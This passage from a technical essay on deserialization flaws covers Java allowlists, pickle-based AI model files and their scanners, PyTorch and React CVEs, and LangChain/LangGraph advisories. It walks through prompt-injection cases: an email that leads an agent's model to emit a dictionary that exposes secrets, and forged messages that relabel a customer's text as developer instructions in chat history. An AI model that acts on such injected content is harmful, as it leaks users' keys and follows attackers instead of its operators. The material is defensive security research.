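The lists that do exist are often loose. The researchers collected 109 policies that developers had written for 40 popular applications. The median policy permitted 19.02% of the application's classes.

One reason is that developers often don't know which classes will arrive. Seacord explains that the designers of Java serialization didn't want programmers to have to know, so that classes could change over time. A tight allowlist works against that design. The program's own declarations are little help because, as Sayar and colleagues found, they are often too general.

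OFBiz's size makes this worse, since it has more than two million lines of code and over 25,000 classes. One of its loaders receives a collection of named objects, which many methods then unpack, each expecting its own classes. Zhang and colleagues think even an experienced developer would struggle to identify all of these classes. The OFBiz developers also can't know which classes users will add. According to the wiki, users should put their own classes on the list, though at first "you don't know what to put in your whitelist".

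Developers also have reason to prefer a loose allowlist because it breaks nothing until somebody attacks, which is the same reason Jenkins had to keep its blocklist. OFBiz's list was once too tight because of a bug that made the setting accept only one class, according to Apache OFBiz's *Applied fix from trunk framework for revision*. The developers fixed that in October 2019, the month after they announced the first flaw, whereas the loose "java." pattern went unchallenged until 2021.

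### Deriving the list from the program

Zhang and colleagues built a tool, DeseriGuard, that works out the list from the program's source code. It rests on the observation that a program has to treat a loaded object as some particular class before it can do much with it. Suppose the warehouse program loads an object and then treats it as an order. Each order has a customer field that the programmer declared as "any object", but the code that uses the field only ever handles a person or a company. DeseriGuard would proceed as follows:

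1. It finds the place where the program loads the data.
2. It traces what the program does with the result, and puts the order class on the list.
3. It looks at each field of the order. For the customer it follows the code further, and adds the person and company classes instead of "any object".
4. It repeats this for the fields of those classes, until only simple values such as numbers and strings remain.

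If DeseriGuard can't determine how the program uses a field, it permits the general type and warns the developer that this loader lacks enough protection. While the program runs, a look-ahead check tests whether each class is a permitted class or a subtype of one. The check doesn't search for text in the class name, so it avoids the mistake in OFBiz's comparison.

On average, DeseriGuard's lists permitted 99.12% fewer classes than the 109 lists developers wrote. The median developer-written list permitted 19.02% of an application's classes, compared with 0.04% for DeseriGuard's. But developers can write tight lists by hand when the data are simple. In 11 of the 109 cases, their list was shorter than DeseriGuard's by one to 19 classes.

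The researchers then attacked applications with 12 known vulnerabilities, and DeseriGuard stopped every attack. It slowed the applications' tests by 2.17% on average. It didn't reject any legitimate object in those tests or in a trial deployment on Jenkins and OFBiz with more than 766,000 loading operations.

Two comparisons from the same study help explain this result. A blocklist written from the ysoserial exploits that predated 2021 stopped the original attacks on all 12 applications, but a chain discovered in 2021 got past it in three of them. DeseriGuard blocked that chain too, without an update to its lists. Another tool, which builds its list by recording what a program loads during testing, also stopped all 12 attacks, but in eight cases it left out classes that the application needed. A developer who had to get the application working again might well loosen the list.

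The sample is less varied than the number 12 suggests, since four of the vulnerabilities were in OFBiz and two in Jenkins. But it includes all three OFBiz flaws from 2021, and DeseriGuard stopped the attacks on each of them. The attacks therefore relied on classes that OFBiz did not need to load, and the particular list and the code that applied it had let them through. The list did not have to be short to stop them. For the version with the "java." flaw, DeseriGuard blocked the attack while permitting 1,342 classes, about 4% of the total.

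The evidence suggests that these allowlists failed because they were too broad or because the code applied them wrongly, and that a tight, correctly enforced list can block even gadget chains that nobody had published when it was written.

Zhang and colleagues note that DeseriGuard can't prevent an attack if attackers can find usable gadgets among the classes the application needs. Seacord had already said that with look-ahead checks in general, a permitted class with insecure code leaves the whole system vulnerable. Tightening the list wouldn't help, and the developers would have to rewrite the class or stop loading it.

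None of the 12 applications had this problem, but it may be common among AI agents. An assistant that answers email needs a tool for sending it, and an attacker could use the same tool to steal the user's data.

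## Python pickle and React: scanning files and replacing formats

Java's loader creates objects of whatever classes the data specifies. Python's built-in loader, pickle, can also call functions named in the file. People who share AI models as pickle files have tried to make this safer by scanning the files, restricting the loader and moving to another format.

### A file of instructions

Hugging Face runs the largest site for sharing AI models. Its documentation page, Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, describes a pickle as "a stack of instructions". Python runs them in order on a small interpreter called the Pickle Machine. Written as a pickle, the teapot order would contain roughly these instructions:

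1. Import the class `shop.Order`.
2. Create an empty object of that class.
3. Read the number, item, quantity and note.
4. Copy those values into the object's fields.
5. Stop and return the object.

The import instruction also accepts functions, and another instruction calls an imported function with values from the file. Programmers use this to restore objects that need special code. In an example from *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a class restores its objects by calling a function that reads numbers from a separate file. But the Pickle Machine will also call almost any other Python function. A pickle can't contain its own functions, as Hugging Face notes, but Python has built-in functions that run any text as code. An attacker therefore needs only one call, rather than a gadget chain as in Java.

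AI developers adopted pickle because it was convenient. A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, along with settings and objects that describe its structure. Pickle comes with Python, the main language for AI work, and can save nearly all of this without a custom file format. In 2018 PyTorch, a leading library for building models, made pickle its official format. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), this effectively made pickle the industry standard.

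Warnings about untrusted pickles have been public since 2011. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the risk was acceptable while the field was young, but not once developers routinely loaded models from strangers. Kellas and colleagues cite several discoveries of harmful pickles on Hugging Face, including some that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

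### Scanning model files

Hugging Face scans every file users upload. For a pickle, it reads the instructions without running them, lists the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. It uses picklescan, an open-source tool that checks imports against a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

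Picklescan's blocklist has the same weakness as the Java blocklists. Liu and colleagues found 133 gadgets, which here are ordinary Python functions that can indirectly carry out a dangerous operation. The best scanner they tested missed 89% of them.

A scanner can also fail by interpreting a file differently from the loader. Java's look-ahead filter can't fail this way because it is part of the loader and checks the same class names that the loader is about to use. A scanner is a separate program that has to predict what the loader will do. According to JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), picklescan must interpret files "precisely as PyTorch would", and any difference may let an attacker hide code.

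In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two harmful models on Hugging Face that the site had not marked as unsafe. The models exploited a difference between how picklescan and the pickle loader read files. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, whereas the loader runs each instruction as it reads it. The loader could therefore run harmful code in a damaged file that picklescan had failed to analyse. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed picklescan. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique than a finished attack.

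An advisory carried by GitLab in March 2025 describes another way past picklescan, using altered archives that PyTorch would load although picklescan had not detected the pickle inside. In June, JFrog reported three more flaws, which picklescan's maintainers fixed in September. In two of them, picklescan stopped with an error on a file that PyTorch would still load. In the third, it matched names too narrowly and labelled a dangerous import only "suspicious". GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) attributes another bypass to a difference in how picklescan and PyTorch read the same field. A second 2026 advisory carried by GitLab describes a flaw that let attackers bypass every entry on picklescan's blocklist.

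RadicalNotion.AI's *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* counts 58 register entries for picklescan since 2025, 54 of them with a public exploit. The total partly reflects how many researchers were looking. None of the entries is in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, but the two models that ReversingLabs found show that absence from the catalogue doesn't mean nobody has tried an attack.

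The disagreements are hard to eliminate because a model file is rarely a bare pickle. Developers pack pickles into archives with other files and compress them in various ways, and AI libraries still support older formats. Liu and colleagues identified 22 ways that five AI frameworks load pickles, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. JFrog advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason, which would at least stop them from treating an error as a clean result.

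Scanners also raise many false alarms. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 706 harmless pickle-based models, most of which had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. Picklescan finished scanning 697 of them and wrongly flagged 177 (25.4%). The sample also included 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", but the researchers found nothing malicious in them. Most of these were image-recognition models that had a legitimate reason to use a general-purpose Python function that attackers can also use.

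An allowlist scanner can raise even more false alarms. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that can enforce a list of safe imports when a program loads a pickle. When Qin and colleagues tested Fickling with its default list, it flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it scanned. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, Fickling also rated some unsafe pickles as likely safe until version 0.1.6, because its blocklist was missing a module.

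Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, to address both problems. The AI framework opens the model file as usual, and DITTO intercepts the pickle just before the framework would load it, so the scanner doesn't rely on assumptions about how the framework unpacks the file. DITTO then simulates the pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, records how the file would use each suspicious import, and passes that record to a language model to evaluate.

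The researchers tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones over three runs. The older scanners did much worse, but the malicious set consisted of known attacks and ones the researchers had devised. DITTO may also have a new weakness to prompt injection, because its language model reads text that an attacker wrote.

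### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's `weights_only` mode restricts what a pickle may import. It permits a small set of functions and classes that ordinary models need and raises an error if a file references anything else. The check runs inside the loader, as it does with Java's filter. PyTorch 1.13 introduced the mode as an option, and PyTorch 2.6 made it the default.

In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) recorded a critical flaw, scored 9.3 out of 10, in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. It let a model file run code even when loaded in this mode, which PyTorch's documentation had described as safe. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, points out in the advisory carried by Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* that people used the mode because they knew ordinary loading was unsafe. The flaw therefore exposed the more careful users, but not people who got the mode by default, because PyTorch 2.6 contained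 the fix.

A second flaw followed in January 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), a malicious model file loaded in `weights_only` mode could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10 fixed the flaw. The fault was in how the loader handled the file, so a tighter allowlist is not a reliable remedy.

The mode also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickles. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model needed something outside PyTorch's default list. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

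Users can add to the list, but they have to decide for themselves what is safe. Some library developers switch the mode off instead. The language-processing library flair does this because its models need functions and classes that aren't on the list. Anyone who loads a flair model through the library loses the protection, regardless of PyTorch's default.

### PickleBall: a list for each library

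Kellas and colleagues argue that a single list can't suit every library. Their tool, PickleBall, builds a separate list from each library's source code, much as DeseriGuard does for Java applications. It starts with the model class the library is meant to load. If a class names a function for restoring its objects, PickleBall permits that function and follows the types of the values passed to it. Otherwise it permits the class and its subclasses, and follows the types of their fields.

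PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a pickle may import and what it may call. For the 16 libraries in the study, it permitted 767 to 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls.

Python programs can add fields to an object while they run, so the analysis sometimes misses something a model needs. If a pickle imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Some models load this way because the missing part is just a leftover record of their training.

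The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones. A harmless model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same result as it did with ordinary pickle. They compared PickleBall with `weights_only` and two scanners. ModelScan inspects a file before it loads, while ModelTracer monitors what the file does as it loads.

| Tool | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models rejected, of 252 |
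|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| `weights_only` | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall blocked all the malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for `weights_only`. It took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and added a median of 1.75% to loading time. The researchers first had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand because their analysis software couldn't handle some Python features.

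Of the 51 rejected models, 44 came from two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. They were rejected mostly because their files used inconsistent names for the same classes, which looks fixable. Two others, from the speech library MeloTTS, loaded correctly but then opened a second pickle, which PickleBall blocked. Jenkins's old blocklist had failed to cover this kind of nested loading.

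PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but none of them was designed to defeat it, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. Earlier scanners had identified 82 of the models, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions or choosing their inputs, though they knew of no such attack.

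### Safetensors

Most of what a pickle can do is unnecessary for storing weights. Hugging Face released a format called safetensors in September 2022 that stores little else. A safetensors file begins with a header in JSON, which lists each array of numbers, and the numbers themselves follow. Simplified, the header entry for one array might look like this:

```
name:      layer1.weight
type:      16-bit number
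shape:     512 rows, 256 columns
location:  bytes 0 to 262,144
```

The type in the entry is only a type of number. The loader uses the entry to find the right bytes and arrange them in rows and columns, and it has no instruction for importing a class or calling a function. The program that loads the model has to supply the code that describes its structure. A researcher can't use the format to save an arbitrary Python object, but the loader doesn't need a list of safe functions.

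Safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. A supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* calls it a "de facto standard" for distributing models with downloadable weights. Data from Qin and colleagues broadly support this for new models. They examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and only 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based models.

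In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. The drop is smaller than it looks, because they included repositories of any age and relied on file extensions, while Qin and colleagues studied only new repositories and checked doubtful files. Even so, it appears that most people publishing popular models now avoid pickle, while many older models are still available in it.

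Pickle files also remain in repositories that have adopted safetensors. Developers who convert a model often keep the old file for users whose software needs it. In the March 2025 data, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, compared with more than 400 million for those with only pickles. Some people who adapt a safetensors model add a pickle containing the training settings when they publish their version. The 929 recent repositories included some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

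### The cost of removing BinaryFormatter

Hugging Face could introduce safetensors while pickle still worked, so nobody had to convert existing models at once. Microsoft instead left BinaryFormatter out of .NET Core 1.0, a new version of its platform. According to Microsoft's migration guide, customers had no clear way to move to something safer, and their demands led the company to restore the loader in version 2.0. Microsoft then disabled it by default in one type of project after another. Since .NET 9, the built-in version raises an error whenever a program uses it, and Microsoft has removed the settings that could turn it back on.

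Programs that depended on BinaryFormatter had to change. Infragistics' *Binary Formatter in NET 9* says the removal caused "a large breaking change" in the company's interface components, many of which used BinaryFormatter to save and restore their state. The workaround it gives is to install Microsoft's compatibility package, which still contains BinaryFormatter, and turn on a setting with "Unsafe" in its name. DevExpress' *Component changes due to the deprecation of BinaryFormatter* describes a more thorough change. The company moved its components off BinaryFormatter, which they had used to put whole data objects on the clipboard. This affected customers whose code expected to find those objects there.

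The compatibility package weakens the removal of BinaryFormatter. In DevClass' *Microsoft makes breaking change in .NET 9 for security*, one developer worries that companies will install the package, tell their security scanners to ignore it and put off replacing BinaryFormatter indefinitely. Microsoft's Barry Dorrans replies that when .NET Core 1.0 appeared without BinaryFormatter, somebody copied the old code and released it as a package. If people will use BinaryFormatter anyway, an official package at least gives Microsoft some control over the copy they use. The older .NET Framework still includes BinaryFormatter, though Microsoft recommends against using it there too.

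### How React's text format came to run code

React is a widely used library for building web pages, and recent versions can run part of a page's code on the server. Its Server Functions let code in the browser call a function on the server almost as if that function were in the browser too. If the teapot shop had a function for cancelling orders, React in the browser would turn a call to it into a web request, and React on the server would turn the request back into a function call.

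The two sides communicate through a protocol called Flight, which writes values as text much like JSON but adds markers for things JSON can't express, such as dates, results that have not arrived yet and references to server functions. Flight is therefore not a data-only format, even though its messages can look like plain data.

On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported that an attacker could, without logging in, send a request that made the server run code when React deserialized the request. Four days later, React (2025) published a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-55182, which has the maximum severity score of 10. According to Snyk's *Security Advisory* (2025), the attack worked reliably in default configurations.

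Many exposed developers had not deliberately used the risky feature. The React team warned that an application without any Server Functions could still be vulnerable if it supported Server Components, the wider system for running page code on the server. The flaw also affected Next.js and other frameworks that included React's packages, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025) cautioned that any tool built on those packages might also be vulnerable. Aqua Security reported that attackers were soon exploiting the flaw.

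On 11 December, React (2025) announced more flaws in the same packages, which could let attackers disable a server or read its source code. The new flaws affected versions that developers had installed to fix the first one, so those developers had to upgrade again. React noted that a critical flaw commonly leads to the discovery of others.

Microsoft's warning about loaders whose input indicates which objects to create applies to Flight as well as to BinaryFormatter. Flight's JSON-like text gave no protection once React let messages refer to functions and other active objects. Safetensors has so far avoided this problem by staying limited in what it can save. Outside auditors have examined it, and Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operations in it. Extending it to save any Python object would require adding some of the abilities that make pickle dangerous.

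Even a simple file format can be unsafe if the program reading it uses its values to decide what code to run. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found several AI libraries that passed a model's metadata to another library, which used it to choose which classes to create. An attacker could put code in the metadata, and a vulnerable library would run it when loading the model. Popular models that use these libraries have been downloaded tens of millions of times, though Unit 42 had found no malicious examples as of December 2025.

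## LangChain and LangGraph: deserialization flaws in agent frameworks

An agent that works through a task in many steps has to save its progress, and its framework needs a loader to read that saved record back. LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications on language models. LangGraph, from the same developers, is for agents that keep their state from one step to the next. In December 2025 the security company Cyata (2025) put LangChain's downloads at about 98 million a month, and in June 2026 another security company, Check Point, put LangGraph's at about 46.5 million a month.

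Between November 2025 and June 2026, the developers published a series of advisories about loaders that could build objects from untrusted data. Five of them show how the flaws and the fixes developed:

| Flaw | Made public | Severity | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, CVE-2025-64439 | November 2025 | 7.4 | Data that the application saves in a checkpoint |
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | December 2025 | 9.3 | Data that the application saves and reloads, including some model output |
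| LangGraph, CVE-2026-28277 | March 2026 | 6.8 | The stored checkpoints themselves |
| LangChain, CVE-2026-44843 | May 2026 | 8.2 | Structured input that the application passes on unchanged |
| LangGraph, CVE-2026-48775 | June 2026 | 6.8 | The stored checkpoints themselves |

The scores are out of 10. The first uses a newer version of the scoring system than the others, so it is only roughly comparable.

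The last column affects which defences can work. If attackers can only supply a value that the application saves, the saving code has a chance to make that value harmless. Only the loader can stop attackers who can alter the stored data directly.

### A fallback format in LangGraph, November 2025

At each step, LangGraph saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state from which it can resume. It normally writes checkpoints in msgpack, a compact binary format. According to GitHub's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5*, the advisory for the first flaw, older versions switched to a JSON mode when msgpack failed on certain invalid characters. In JSON mode, a record in the data could make the loader rebuild a custom object by calling a constructor. The loader did not restrict what the record could specify as the constructor, so an attacker could make it run arbitrary Python functions.

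The attacker had to get the application to save hostile data in this mode. The attacker's code then ran when the agent next loaded the checkpoint. Applications that saved only trusted data were at less risk, but an agent's state often includes material it has read, such as web pages and other agents' reports.

A developer who knew that LangGraph used msgpack could easily have overlooked the JSON mode. Jenkins later had a similar problem with a fallback route.

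LangGraph's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0 of the checkpoint package. They added an allowlist of exact module and class combinations and deprecated saving in JSON mode, which removed the fallback. Jenkins and XStream had spent years extending blocklists before switching to allowlists. The change was also easier for LangGraph's users, who did not have to alter their code.

### LangChain's reserved key, December 2025

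LangChain saves its own objects as Python dictionaries, which are sets of labelled values. The loader recognizes a LangChain object by the key "lc" in its dictionary, and other fields give the kind of object. Together, the key and these fields act as a type marker.

An ordinary dictionary can also contain a key called "lc". The saving code therefore has to escape such dictionaries, altering them so that the loader treats them as ordinary data. GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) attributes the flaw to two saving functions that did not escape them.

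For any plain value $x$, a correct pair of functions should satisfy

$$\text{load}(\text{save}(x)) = x$$

Serializing a plain dictionary and then deserializing it should return the same dictionary. In LangChain, if the dictionary contained the reserved key, deserializing it could instead return a live object or one of the application's passwords.

Suppose the teapot shop uses an agent built on LangChain to answer customers' emails. An attack could go as follows:

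1. An attacker sends an email containing a prompt injection, and the agent's model reads it.
2. The model's response includes a dictionary with the reserved key. The dictionary ends up in one of the metadata fields that LangChain keeps alongside the text of a response.
3. The application streams a log of the agent's work, and LangChain saves the response as part of that process. The saving code copies the dictionary without escaping it.
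4. LangChain loads the saved data again. The loader finds the reserved key and takes the dictionary for one of the framework's own objects.
5. The loader builds the object or fetches the secret that the dictionary names.

The application loads only data it saved itself, and the attacker needs only to influence one value in that data before it is saved, without ever touching the saved copy. In most of the Java cases, the attacker supplied the whole serialized object. Microsoft, in warning about programs that read back their own saved state, assumed that an attacker would swap the file or break into the storage.

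Cyata's researcher found the flaw after auditing the loader, which worked as intended. The error was a missing step in the saving code and had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. A reviewer who searches only for dangerous loading code could easily miss an error like this.

#### The 12 affected flows

GitHub lists 12 ways in which an application could be vulnerable. They fall into these groups:

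| What the application does | Flows |
|---|---|
| Streams events or logs through two older interfaces | 2 |
| Calls the loader directly, on untrusted data or on data it saved earlier | 2 |
| Keeps a conversation's history, or loads chats from recorded runs | 2 |
| Loads documents from various kinds of store | 3 |
| Reuses cached model outputs | 1 |
| Loads shared prompts from LangChain's public hub | 1 |
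| Evaluates recorded runs | 1 |

Many of these are routine features, and a developer could use several of them without calling the loader. The most common route was the metadata fields of model responses. One of the streaming interfaces already had a second version that was not vulnerable.

#### What the loader could do

LangChain already had an allowlist that limited which Python classes an attacker could choose, but two features of the loader still made the flaw serious.

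The first was its handling of secrets. When LangChain saves data, it replaces each password or access key with a reference. When the loader found such a reference, by default it looked up the value in the program's environment variables, the settings where developers often keep keys. If that value appeared in a reply or in the conversation's history, the attacker might be able to read it.

Cyata also found a way to steal secrets without seeing any reply. The allowlist included a class for connecting to models on Amazon's cloud service that made a network request as soon as the loader built it. An attacker could choose where the request went and make it carry a secret. GitHub's advisory lists three families of permitted classes, and the Amazon class belongs to none of them, so the allowlist was apparently broader than the advisory suggests.

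Most permitted classes did nothing harmful when instantiated, and Cyata had to search for one that did. Seacord had warned that classes permitted by a Java allowlist could still be harmful. The Amazon class was on the list for a legitimate reason, since connecting to models is a basic function of the framework.

Running code was harder. The allowlist included a prompt template class that supports Jinja2, a template language that can run Python code when the application fills in a template. Cyata found no way to trigger this through loading alone, and the application would also have had to fill in the rebuilt template.

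#### The fixes and the score

LangChain's developers made four changes:

- The saving functions now escape ordinary dictionaries that contain the reserved key.
- The loader has a narrower default allowlist, which developers can extend by naming classes.
- The loader no longer reads secrets from environment variables by default.
- The loader blocks Jinja2 templates by default.

The first change fixed the reported error. The other three limit the damage if hostile data reaches the loader another way, though they can break applications that relied on the old defaults.

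Cyata's researcher reported the flaw on 4 December, and the developers published the advisory and fixes less than three weeks later. They paid a $4,000 bounty, while the project's earlier awards had not exceeded $125. LangChain's JavaScript version had the same escaping error, with a severity score of 8.6 in OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025).

The maintainers scored the Python flaw 9.3. Analysts at NIST, the US standards agency, scored it 8.2 in NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* because they differed on one factor, whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. Under both ratings, an attacker needed no account and no action by a user.

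### LangGraph's default format, March 2026

In February 2026, LangGraph's developers disclosed another unsafe fallback, this time in the cache that stores results for reuse. According to GitHub's *GHSA-MHR3-J7M5-C7C9* (2026), the cache could switch to pickle when msgpack failed. Caching was off by default, and an attacker needed write access to the cache, which kept the severity score to 6.6. The developers disabled the fallback in version 4.0.0 of the checkpoint package.

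The March flaw was in msgpack loading itself, which LangGraph used by default. Basic msgpack handles plain values, but developers can add types, and LangGraph had added some that rebuilt Python objects. React's Flight protocol had become dangerous in much the same way. According to GitHub's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), an attacker who could alter a stored checkpoint might be able to run code when the agent loaded it.

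#### An allowlist that users have to switch on

The developers added a strict mode that lets the loader rebuild only a small built-in set of types, such as dates, decimal numbers and file paths, along with any classes the developer names. The name has to match exactly, which avoids the loose comparison that undermined the allowlist in Apache OFBiz.

LangGraph can also build much of the list automatically. Developers describe an agent as a graph of steps and declare the types of data that pass between them. In strict mode, LangGraph collects these types when it prepares the graph to run, and adds common message classes. DeseriGuard does something similar for Java, but it also tracks how the program uses each object. LangGraph relies on the declarations, so it may find few specific types if a declaration is very general.

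Unless the user turned on strict mode or supplied a list, the loader still rebuilt every type and only logged a warning about unfamiliar ones. That warning may help somebody investigate an attack later, but it doesn't prevent one. Java's filter also lets through classes that match no pattern.

LangGraph may also skip the allowlist in strict mode, with a warning, when the component that stores checkpoints doesn't support it. Custom code that developers install for rebuilding objects can bypass the list too.

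The public records conflict on whether the flaw has a fix. GitHub lists LangGraph 1.0.10 as the fixed version, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) repeats the register's statement that "No known patch is public". Upgrading to 1.0.10 gave users a protection that they still had to turn on.

#### How an attacker could get around the need for write access

An attacker who can write to the checkpoint store has usually already broken into the database or stolen someone's login details. GitHub therefore classes the March flaw as a way for an intruder to do more damage, because they could go from altering stored data to running code inside the application, where other passwords and keys may be available. The developers had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw and knew of no practical way to do so in existing deployments.

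A few months earlier, an attacker could supply a fabricated checkpoint without write access to the store. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, describes a separate SQL injection flaw in the component that stores LangGraph checkpoints in SQLite, a small database. The flaw let an attacker make a database query return the fabricated checkpoint, which LangGraph then loaded as if it had come from the store. The attack worked only if the application let users search an agent's past states with their own filters.

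Porat, who had also found the "lc" flaw, reported both parts of this attack on 19 November 2025. LangGraph's developers fixed the SQL injection on 10 December, almost three months before they published the msgpack advisory. Their March statement was therefore consistent with Porat's findings for users who had installed the December fix, but other users could still be vulnerable to the combined attack.

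Check Point notes that the component for the Redis database had a similar injection flaw, which the developers fixed in February. This attack did not affect LangChain's own hosting service, which uses a different database. The moderate score for the msgpack flaw is reasonable when the checkpoint store is secure, but a flaw elsewhere can remove that protection.

### A broad allowlist inside LangChain, May 2026

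In December, LangChain's developers had narrowed the loader's default allowlist. Some of the framework's older internal code overrode that default with the broadest list available, according to GitHub's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026). An attacker could choose any class on LangChain's full list, though not arbitrary Python classes. The code allowed more classes than it needed, a mistake comparable to the "java." pattern in OFBiz.

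The known problem areas were the two older streaming interfaces and the component that stores conversation history, all of which were among the 12 flows in the December advisory. The developers had fixed the saving code and changed the loader's default, but this internal code did not use the default.

GitHub lists four conditions, all of which an application has to meet to be exposed:

1. It accepts structured input, such as JSON, from users or the network.
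2. It does not reduce that input to a fixed, harmless form before passing it to LangChain.
3. The attacker's nested dictionaries or lists survive in LangChain's record of the run.
4. It uses an interface that later loads the record.

A chatbot that converts each request to plain text is therefore unlikely to be vulnerable. An agent that receives records from other agents may have more reason to keep their structure, which would make it more likely to meet the first three conditions.

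The May release also fixed a way to bypass the escaping introduced in December. An error in how LangChain recognised references to secrets let some dictionaries skip escaping and reach the loader as framework objects. Plain values therefore still did not always survive saving and loading unchanged, as they should. OFBiz's allowlist had likewise been both too broad and incorrectly enforced.

#### False messages in a saved conversation

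An attacker could exploit the May flaw without finding a class that runs code or contacts a network. LangChain has message classes for user messages, model replies and developer instructions. Suppose a customer submits an online form to the teapot shop with data in one field laid out like a saved LangChain message. The vulnerable loader turns this data into a real message object, and LangChain stores it in the conversation's history. On later turns, the model may read it as its own earlier reply or as an instruction from the developer.

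Plain text can poison an agent's memory even when the loader has no flaw. The loader flaw also gives the text a false label. Without the flaw, the text would have stayed part of a customer's form, and the application could at least have presented it to the model as coming from the customer.

A tighter class allowlist would not reliably prevent this, because a loader for chat history needs to accept messages. LangChain's narrower default from December permits the message classes because they are part of its core package, and LangGraph's strict mode automatically adds common message classes to its list. DeseriGuard has the same limit. The message object in this case is harmless as code and does damage only if a model reads it and acts on it.

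To prevent the false label, the application has to establish where a message came from. For example, it could ignore any role stated in a customer's form and always record the contents as the customer's words. GitHub's advice to reduce input to a plain string or a message's text has much the same effect.

#### Retiring the old interfaces

LangChain's developers decided to deprecate all three interfaces. They had been recommending newer alternatives but had never formally deprecated the old ones. Jenkins had likewise deprecated its old command-line protocol in 2017. Deprecation doesn't remove an interface from applications that already use it, so application owners still have to install the fixed release and move to the alternatives.

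The developers also planned to require callers to specify which objects the loader may rebuild. They warned against using it to read requests, tool inputs or chat messages. The loader was meant for trusted saved objects, but programmers, including some of LangChain's own, had used it more widely because it was convenient.

Another advisory that month concerned prompts that people share through LangSmith, a companion service to LangChain. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) dates it to 13 May. A shared prompt can contain saved objects and settings as well as text, so PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) advises developers to treat prompts as "executable configuration". One setting is the address where the application sends its model requests. An attacker who changes it could receive those requests, possibly with confidential documents and access keys.

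The LangSmith software used to treat a stranger's public prompt the same as one from the user's own organisation. It now refuses public prompts unless the developer turns on an option whose name starts with "dangerously". Prompts from the organisation still load without that option, so an attacker with a stolen key could plant a hostile one there. People who download a prompt may expect only text, much as people who downloaded pickle models expected only weights.

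### LangGraph's JSON loader again, June 2026

LangGraph's developers had deprecated saving in JSON mode in November, but the loader could still read JSON checkpoints. They disclosed another flaw in this code on 16 June (OSV, *CVE-2026-48775*, 2026). An attacker who could alter stored checkpoints might be able to make the loader build objects the application did not expect, and possibly run code.

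The loader had kept more than one way to rebuild an object, including a method that skipped the usual validation. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-59230* (2026), June's fix only lets it call a class's ordinary constructor with the values in the record. This restricts what the loader can do with a class, whereas November's fix restricted which classes the data could name. PickleBall makes a similar distinction by keeping separate lists for imports and calls.

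LangGraph's own saving code had not needed the removed methods since it moved to msgpack. Removing them affected only some checkpoints from before October 2025, which now load as plain dictionaries instead of objects. This was much less disruptive than the new allowlist in Jenkins.

Experts disagreed about how dangerous this code was. On 11 June, five days before the flaw became public, Porat set the JSON route aside because it did not lead to code execution. A researcher at another company, CyStack, reported the June flaw.

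GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) lists the severity as 6.8 and version 4.1.1 as the fix. As with the March flaw, the attacker must first be able to alter the stored checkpoints, and the developers knew of no exploitation.

As of September 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint package* listed no flaws after the June one. But the list omits the February cache flaw, so it may be missing others.

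The number of advisories in just over seven months does not prove that LangChain and LangGraph are less safe than other frameworks. Porat found several of the flaws, and publicity about one may have led other researchers to look for more, as happened with Java after 2015. The types of error are more informative than the number. The developers used allowlists from the start of this series, but hostile data still got through when a list was broad, older code did not apply the tighter version, or a permitted class could itself do harm.

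### Similar flaws in other agent frameworks

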